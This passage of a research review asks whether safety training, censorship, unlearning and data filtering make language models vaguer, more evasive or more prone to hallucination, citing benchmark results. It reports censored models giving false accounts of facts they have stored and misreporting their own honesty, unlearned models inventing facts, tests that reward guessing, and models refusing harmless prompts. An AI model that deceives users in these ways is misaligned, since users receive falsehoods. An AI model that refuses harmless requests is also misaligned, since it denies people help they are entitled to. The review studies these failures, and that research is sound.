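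| Answer | Before training | After, γ = 2 | After, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 78% | 97% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |

The value of γ for real chatbots is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token probabilities, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates cannot be used in it directly.

A typical answer can be specific. "Sarin" is the typical answer to the question about Tokyo, so sharpening should make the model more likely to give it. Sharpening would favor "a toxic gas" only if raters thought the two answers equally good and the original model was more likely to write the vaguer one. It could also favor a familiar falsehood if raters missed the error.

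*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that reward models favor vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 technical questions so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They then compared the choices of human reviewers with those of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Both the reward models and the chatbots chose the vague version more often than people did.

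Vague answers may therefore come partly from the reward models that stand in for human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so the training data penalizes them less. When they retrained the reward models on examples that marked vague answers down, the models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 points. But they did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the effect on the answers users see is unknown.

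Typicality bias and the preference for vague answers can both arise whenever a model learns from preferences, even if none of the examples concern safety. A generic answer from a safety-trained chatbot is therefore weak evidence that safety training made the answer generic.

### Loss of variety within and across models

If training sharpens a model's preferences, its answers should also become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered every prompt 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

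Jiang and colleagues do not establish why this happens. They list pre-training data, alignment, memorization and contamination with AI-written text among the possible causes.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores exaggerate how alike the answers are. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as a reference point, and those answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs still had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8.

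Some convergence remains after this correction, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. In a set of answers from 43 of the original models, 90% of the metaphors for time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a matching set of human answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through each stage of training for two versions of the open model Olmo 3. The Think version learned to write a chain of thought, and the Instruct version learned to answer directly. The table shows the average change in variety on 15 tasks, as a percentage of the original model's variety:

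| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety when it learned from examples written by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused the loss. Preference training was not the main cause in either version. Versions that went through reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of their variety on average. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied, so a loss is not inevitable.

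Less variety can be an improvement on factual questions. On grade-school mathematics problems, much of the variety that disappeared consisted of wrong answers. The original Olmo model was correct on 56% of attempts and Think on 93%, yet every version solved 94–97% of the problems at least once when given 16 attempts.

A model whose answers have become less varied can still have the less typical ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they kept getting the same few states, such as California and Texas. They then used verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, the technique increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, though *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports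 that simply asking for all the answers at once works about as well.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made while a model answers cannot restore variety on their own, but they tested removing the chain of thought, not asking for several answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, for example by asking for unexpected imagery, cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. It did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

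### Measuring how specific an answer is

Variety and specificity are different. A model that answers "sarin" every time shows no variety, but its answer is as specific as the question requires. To find out whether training makes answers more general, researchers have to grade how specific the answers are.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, compare each answer with a list of correct answers, ordered from the most specific to the least. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any of them. If it matches the one in position i, it also earns

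informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1)),

where λ determines how quickly the credit falls as answers become less specific. False answers and non-answers both earn zero.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give −1 for a false answer and 0 for no answer. A correct answer earns more the further it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years:

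score = log(1,000 years ÷ period named) ÷ log(1,000 years ÷ 1 day).

Suppose a user asks for the date of the Tokyo subway attack, which was March 20, 1995. With λ set to 0.5, the two methods would score possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Type | Informativeness | Ellinger and Groh's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20, 1995 | Correct and exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| March 1995 | Correct but coarse | 0.61 | 0.73 |
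| 1995 | Correct but coarse | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| The twentieth century | Correct but very coarse | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| March 22, 1995 | Hallucination | 0 | −1 |
| "I can't help with that" | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The answer "1995" is true but leaves out the day. "March 22, 1995" looks more informative but is false, and the refusal gives no information about the date. Under SimpleQA's grading rules, "1995" would probably count as not attempted, just like the refusal.

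The table uses strict grading. Yona and colleagues match answers by the words they share, so a lenient setting could accept March 22, 1995 because it shares "March" and "1995" with a correct answer.

The scoring method also determines when guessing raises the expected score. Suppose a model is certain of the year and has a probability p of guessing the right day. Under Ellinger and Groh's method, the guess averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which beats the 0.54 for "1995" only if p is above 77%. Under the informativeness score, guessing is better once p exceeds 37%. If only an exact date gets credit and errors aren't penalized, guessing is always better.

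On short, harmless questions, models tend to be too specific rather than too vague. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the date of birth of a man named Mark Bils, they got three different dates, all in 1958, and only the year was right. Combining several sampled answers into one consistent with all of them raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average across the models they tested.

Ellinger and Groh trained four open models to give the most specific date or place on which at least 16 of 20 sampled answers agreed. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 points. Some of that gain comes from the measure itself, which counts a correct year as accurate. But the score that gives less credit to coarse answers also rose, so the models had previously been giving details they could not get right. This is evidence against the idea that post-training generally makes factual answers vaguer, although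 neither study compared models before and after safety training.

Longer answers need a different measure. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) describes one approach, which is to split the answer into atomic facts, single statements that a grader can check one by one. The result should include both the number of true facts and their share of the total. For example, if one answer contains ten facts, eight of them true, and another contains only three, all true, the shorter answer has the higher share (100% against 80%) but gives the reader five fewer true facts.

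Making answers more general can therefore improve a factuality score. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) reports this trade-off between detail and factuality on SimpleQA and another set of questions after rewriting uncertain claims less specifically. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model trained to drop its least certain details when the user demands only correct facts. In that setting, 23.6% of its answers contained no unverified facts, compared with none from the versions without this training. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommends reporting both how much detail an answer keeps and how much of the answer is supported.

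Specificity is also harder to judge outside dates and places. Ellinger and Groh had two people compare 200 pairs of answers to a wider range of questions, who agreed on only 68% of the pairs. Researchers would need many questions to detect a small loss of detail.

With enough questions, researchers could test whether safe-completions make harmless answers more general by giving the same questions to the two model versions from OpenAI's controlled experiment and counting the true and false facts in each answer. They could then ask the safe-completion version directly for any detail it left out. A correct reply would show that the model had stored the fact. Repeating the test would show whether the model reliably omits the detail until someone asks for it.

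## Training that hides or removes particular facts

Developers can also target particular facts in training. Censorship training teaches a model to evade a subject or give a false account of it. Unlearning is meant to erase facts the model has already learned, and data filtering keeps them out of the training text. All three methods can lead to the same wrong answer, although the fact may be intact, damaged or absent in the model.

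### Models trained to censor politics

Several Chinese developers release open models that avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used them to study false answers about facts a model has stored.

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tibet, Taiwan and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Qwen3-32B answered all 960 questions five times, and another model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, used 10 to tune their methods and tested the models on the other 90.

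They also needed a list of facts to check the answers against. GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these topics, answered each question 20 times. The researchers kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a different model confirmed. The final list had more than 1,500 facts, such as that people remember the Tiananmen protests with candles and the image of "Tank Man".

Each model then answered every question ten times. The two Qwen3 models ran with reasoning off, which made little difference to their honesty:

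| Model | Reference facts mentioned | Answers contradicting a reference fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 43.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The researchers chose the questions that Qwen3-32B answered worst, so these rates do not describe how the models answer political questions in general. The selection also favored falsehoods over refusals, because a false answer scored 0 and a refusal scored 50. A different selection could have produced mostly refusals. GPT-4.1 mini also has an advantage, because the reference facts came from its answers.

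Many of the answers were evasive but not false. About 46% of DeepSeek-R1's answers neither refused nor contradicted a reference fact. Even if every fact the model mentioned appeared in these answers, the answers would have left out roughly two-thirds of the reference facts on average.

The models had still stored many of the facts. Qwen3-32B answered each question ten times, and it stated 69% of the reference facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so for only 26%, but the researchers raised this to 73% with a method that used no material about the censored topics, so the model must have learned the additional facts earlier.

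The models could also usually recognize their own false answers when the researchers presented them as another model's work. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones, while the smaller model flagged 95.5% and 29%. When the researchers instead asked the smaller model directly whether its last response was inaccurate, it said that 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones were inaccurate. A model's reports about its own honesty can therefore be much less reliable than its judgments of the same answers when they are attributed to another model.

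This is strong evidence that the models withhold facts they have stored. It is weaker evidence about which stage of training causes this, because Casademunt and colleagues did not compare the models with versions from before post-training. Some of the false accounts could come from official Chinese text in the pre-training data.

Counting refusals would miss much of this behavior. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) followed one family of models through three generations. The refusal rate on politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero, while the answers moved closer to the Chinese government's position. The size of that shift is uncertain because a single model scored the answers, and on a related task AI judges agreed with a human only 54–57% of the time.

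*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones refused requests about China more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or fictional country. When the request was in Chinese, these models refused less often and changed the subject more often.

### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

DeepSeek-R1 shows its chain of thought, so researchers can check whether its answer leaves out something that appeared in the reasoning. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used DeepSeek's API to ask the model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025).

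Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer at all. Four of these returned an error message and eight returned a blank reply, which suggests an external filter. For the others, Qiu and colleagues calculated

relevance = topic keywords in the answer ÷ topic keywords in the chain of thought × 100.

The score was zero for 72 topics (11.1%). For these topics, the chain of thought contained at least one keyword from the topic, and the answer contained none. The most affected subjects were the legal system, politics and history.

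The study is good evidence of evasion but weaker evidence about recall. The keywords came from the researchers' request, so the model could repeat them in its reasoning without recalling any stored fact. An answer could also discuss the topic without using the keywords. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, scored zero, but even if the true rate for such topics were also 11.1%, a sample of 20 would contain no zero scores about one time in ten (0.889²⁰ ≈ 0.095).

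Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's chains of thought to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared its answers with R1's. Words such as "objective", "data" and "transparency" often appeared only in V3's answers. Some of this difference could come from the change of model, although the two models' answers on the comparison topics were fairly similar.

A model may have stored a fact that appears in neither its chain of thought nor its answer. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's reasoning itself repeated the official position on Taiwan and referred to the need to convey it.

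### Unlearning and the knowledge around its target

To make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge, such as details that could help someone make a biological weapon, researchers start with a forget set, text that represents the knowledge to remove, and usually a retain set, text that represents knowledge to keep. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the usual form of the training objective:

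total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total loss. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and the retain loss falls as it gets better at the retain set. A larger λ better protects the knowledge to be kept.

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent makes the correct text less likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a random direction, while leaving those for other text alone. A third approach trains the model to reply "I don't know".

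Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They made 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten topics and unlearned each set separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then tested the models on the target passages, other passages on the same topic, and passages on different topics.

The main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After gradient ascent, Llama's perplexity was 5.2 times its original level on the target, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on different topics. Two gentler methods did much less damage but also had much less effect on the target.

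To find out whether higher perplexity meant lost knowledge, Su and colleagues gave Llama multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Subject of the questions | Before gradient ascent | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target passages | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Different topics | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The loss on unrelated topics was almost a third of the loss on the target. Gradient ascent is a harsh method with no retain loss to protect other knowledge, so this is more a warning than a typical result.

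Open questions reveal more damage. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, wrote harmless questions using keywords from the forget sets, and removed any that the forget sets could answer. A language model then scored the responses from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, no response received the lowest score, which usually means an incomplete or unintelligible answer. The table shows how many did afterwards:

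| Unlearning method | Harmless nearby questions with the lowest score | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, plus random replies to harmful requests | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent, plus a penalty for changing other answers | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| Training against harmful answers as examples of bad ones | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

After RMU training on biology text, a model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, but its MMLU score fell by only about one point. MMLU contains few questions close to the forget set. It also only requires the model to choose a letter, so some of the damage may be to the model's ability to produce facts more than to the stored facts.

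The study's best-known figure, a failure rate of 98.7%, is much less representative because it comes from a program that searched for prompts on which the unlearned model failed. Such a search can prove that failures exist, but it can't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

Ko and colleagues found the damage hard to repair. When they retrained one model on the harmless questions it had failed, its answers improved, but between 10% and 90% of its answers to the harmful requests became harmful again, depending on the retraining method. They also found new failures when they searched further.

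Newer work still treats side effects on related knowledge as a problem. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on recent benchmarks, standard methods struggle to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related expertise. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites research in which removing one piece of knowledge also affected knowledge that a model could infer from it.

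### What an unlearned model says

Most unlearning methods reward a model for losing the right answer without rewarding it for admitting the loss. Gu and colleagues tested several methods on a set of biology questions about potentially hazardous knowledge. They counted how often each model declined to answer, then asked again to see whether it would decline a second time:

| Version of the model | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
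|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| After RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| After RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| After RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU removed much of the target knowledge from the model but didn't make it decline to answer more often. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it made up a description of the drug. A model trained with a form of gradient ascent produced repeated symbols instead. ReVa, the researchers' own method, aligns the model's hidden states with those it has when it declines to answer, which made its refusals more consistent.

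This is direct evidence that a safety method can replace a specific fact with a falsehood. The model also rarely declined to answer before unlearning, so RMU removed the knowledge but left an existing tendency to answer in place.

Training only on "I don't know" answers has the opposite problem. The model declined to answer more often but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so the training had hidden much of the information it was supposed to remove.

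Even choosing "I don't know" from a list can be misleading. Models trained with gradient ascent often picked that option when it came last. They picked the last option about as often when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose "I don't know" no more often than chance.

A method that rewards a clear refusal can limit the side effects. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model trained to reply "No idea" about certain events. When the model was asked 400 questions about neighboring subjects, each in ten wordings, only 4.2% of its 4,000 answers were refusals or broken repetitions of a refusal. The rate varied from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions on subjects close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

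The response a model is trained to give largely determines what the user sees. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used 100 refusal phrases in training, and the model answered with variations of them. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a trade-off in which aggressive unlearning makes a model less useful, while cautious unlearning lets it replace the removed content with new fabrications.

### Keeping facts out of the training data

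In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the available text and some on filtered text.

The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. A less strict version, used in the final part of training, ran a classifier on these documents and kept the harmless ones.

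The filtered models scored near chance on hazardous biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, so filtering had removed particular knowledge but not the ability to understand the subject.

Filtering can still remove harmless facts. A similar keyword filter for chemical weapons might delete an encyclopedia article on the Tokyo attack because it mentions both "sarin" and "nerve agent". The model could then fail to name the chemical because it never learned which one was used, unless that fact also appeared in documents that passed the filter.

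In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to reduce such losses by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology, the closest subject, but not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

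The protein model ESM3-open shows a similar pattern. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering its pretraining data made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins.

Rathi and Radford asked their models ordinary health questions and found that token filtering made correct answers about ten times less common. Some answers were irrelevant or repetitive, and others were fluent but false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer. The models had learned to answer questions without learning medicine, so their answers were guesses. Larger models might more often detect that they lack the answer.

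Training can teach a filtered model to decline instead, but the results depend on how developers filter the data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. But the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

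### Telling withheld, damaged and missing facts apart

Several tests together can help to show what happened to a fact. This table gives the results one would expect:

| Test | Withheld but stored | Damaged | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times | Right answer appears repeatedly | Right answer appears less often than before | Right answer appears only by luck or inference |
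| Multiple choice | Well above chance | Lower than before, possibly still above chance | Near chance |
| Judge whether a statement is true | Usually succeeds | Less reliable | Near chance |
| Train further on unrelated text | Fact may reappear | Fact may partly reappear | Fact stays missing |

Comparing the model with an earlier version strengthens all these tests, because damage means something has become worse. WikiProfile's storage test can also help, although a censored model may complete the passage with the official account.

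Multiple-choice tests need particular care because some questions give away the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a widely used test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% by chance. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

A classifier trained on a model's hidden states can be even more misleading. In Frank's study, classifiers perfectly separated 48 political and ordinary questions, but they did the same after Frank shuffled the labels at random, because so few examples are easy to separate in a space with thousands of dimensions. The political classifiers usually worked on topics they had not seen, but that shows only that a model recognizes a sensitive subject, not that it has stored the facts about it.

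Further training on text that doesn't contain a fact gives some of the clearest evidence of whether the fact was hidden or removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on unrelated Wikipedia text. Models whose original training data had been filtered to exclude hazardous biology did not get better at it. But models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the relevant hidden states, quickly regained it. Circuit breaking had mostly hidden the knowledge that these models seemed to have lost.

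Supplying the fact in the prompt can also help separate these two cases. Filtered models could use the supplied fact, but models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so their problem was partly in using the information, not just in storing it.

These tests show that the categories overlap. Unlearning may damage some facts and hide others, and even censorship may interfere with recall. When Frank counteracted the censorship in four models, three gave accurate answers, but the fourth named wrong historical events in 72% of cases. Its knowledge of these events seems to have been closely linked to the censorship.

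### How far the findings on censorship apply to safety training

Censorship training can make a model state a falsehood about a fact it has stored. This does not show that ordinary safety training has the same effect, because the two kinds of training usually reward different answers.

A developer who wants to censor the Tiananmen protests can reward a refusal, a change of subject or the official account. The official account is specific and appears in many texts, so a model can easily learn to repeat it. Safety training usually rewards a refusal or a deliberately high-level answer. Developers doing safety training have no reason to reward a model for falsely claiming that the Tokyo subway attackers used mustard gas. If safety training makes a model withhold the word "sarin", the model will most likely refuse or answer vaguely.

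The two kinds of training may also work differently inside a model. In models from three developers, Frank found that the direction for political sensitivity was almost unrelated to the one for safety refusal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05. In a fourth developer's model, the similarity reached 0.93 in the early layers. Results from one developer's censored models may therefore be weak evidence about another developer's safety training.

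*InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates political censorship from general caution. It gave 19 models 50 well-founded claims critical of the Chinese government, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. For ten of the models, the rate of helping with these claims was less than 10 percentage points below the rate for harmless political content. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with the critical claims, doing so for 83% of them and for 70% of the harmless content. Its caution about politics still led it to withhold some harmless content, but it was not especially cautious about criticism of China.

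Safety researchers have occasionally tried to teach models false information on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing biology errors to their training data, hoping to make hazardous knowledge harder to recover. The documents had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps by making the models better at guessing.

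Unlearning that does not reward an honest refusal is the closer parallel to censorship that produces false answers. RMU is a safety method, but it led to falsehoods about Vioxx because the model had lost information and kept answering. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a commercial model has had similar training. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering hazardous text from their training data, but that none says precisely what it removed or how it checked the results.

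## Hallucination rates under lighter and heavier safeguards

Outsiders usually cannot turn off a commercial model's safety training, so they compare different models. If models with heavier safeguards made more false statements, that would support the third part of the claim. But testers calculate hallucination rates in several ways, and the choice of method can change which model looks worse.

### What the errors are divided by

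Suppose two models face the same 100 questions:

| Invented model | Right | False | Skipped | False, out of all questions | False, out of answers given | False, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 35% | 37% | 87.5% |
| B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 15% | 21% | 33% |

Model B is less accurate but hallucinates less. The models' hallucination rates differ by 15 points when calculated as a share of answers given, and by 54 points when calculated as a share of questions not answered correctly.

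OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a report on two open models, divides false answers by all questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, use

hallucination rate = false ÷ (false + partly correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is meant to capture how often a model makes something up when it does not have the right answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either gets wrong or skips, so it can rise even if the model gives no more wrong answers. If model B learned the answers to 20 of the 30 questions it skips, it would get 75 right, 15 wrong and skip 10. Its rate would rise from 33% (15 of 45) to 60% (15 of 25).

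An external filter can lower the same rate. Suppose a filter blocks 20 of model A's questions, of which the model would have answered 12 correctly, answered 7 falsely and skipped 1. If the tester counts blocked questions as not attempted, the totals become 48 right, 28 false and 24 not attempted. The rate then drops from 87.5% to 54%, although the model has not changed and 37% of its answers are still false.

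### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that hallucination begins in pre-training and survives later training because most tests reward guessing. Their explanation does not involve safety checks.

The argument about pre-training starts from a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be turned into a judge by checking whether it gives the statement a probability above some threshold. If the judge often mistakes false statements for valid ones, the model will also write false ones:

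share of false output ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − V/E − δ.

The share of misjudged statements comes from an imaginary test in which half the statements are valid and half are random falsehoods. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because every person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and should be small after pre-training. When V/E and δ are both small, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will write falsehoods roughly 20% of the time or more.

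Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest for a language model to judge. A person's name does not reveal their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date cannot work it out. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. This lower limit does not apply to a finished chatbot, because post-training can teach the model to abstain.

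According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training falls short partly because developers want good scores on tests that work like school exams. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing is never worse. If each false answer costs L points, the average becomes

p − L(1 − p),

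which is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of one point, a model should guess when it is more than 50% sure. Penalties of three and nine points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

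The follow-up also tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When the prompt stated how the answers would be scored, a version of the same remedy improved the scores at every penalty, including zero.

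Without the remedy, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for a false answer was three or nine points. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, even though the prompt stated the scoring rule and they abstained more as the penalty rose. This overconfidence reduces the need to explain false answers by safety training.

The link between test scores and training is less direct. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* came closer to this comparison by rewarding models for saying "I don't know", which reduced their wrong answers.

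### The leading models of 2026

AA-Omniscience is designed to avoid rewarding guesses. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities, and models answer without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out a right one.

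When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists results from about the start of November 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out, on a revised test with the easiest questions removed. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The published scores are enough to work out roughly how often some models gave false answers. In this table, the last column leaves out partly correct answers:

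| Model | Version of the test | Right | False | Hallucination rate | False, out of right and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 are real examples of models B and A, respectively. Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, but it also gives more than four times as many false ones.

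Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 and gave fewer than half as many false answers. But more than half of the answers each model gave were false, even though Haiku often abstained.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without being large or knowledgeable. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small is unlikely to know many specialist facts, so it must have declined most of the questions. This fits the view in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

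The hallucination rate can also make a change between two versions of a model look larger than it is. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1 on the older questions. False answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Right answers rose by the same amount, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the main score did not change.

### Do more cautious models hallucinate more?

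A model can be cautious by abstaining often, by making many safety refusals, or both.

Models that abstain more often usually give fewer false answers per question, partly because an abstention cannot be false. In Haas and colleagues' test of the SimpleQA questions, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate when they answered, but Claude Opus 4 abstained more often. It gave false answers to about 16% of the questions, compared with about 44% for GPT-5.

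Safety refusals are harder to connect with hallucination, because the tests that count one rarely count the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured two kinds of safety behavior in 21 open models. One was the false refusal rate, and the other was harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe answer. Here are five of the models on one of the four sets of prompts:

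| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Llama and DeepSeek fit a simple trade-off between the two errors, but Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both.

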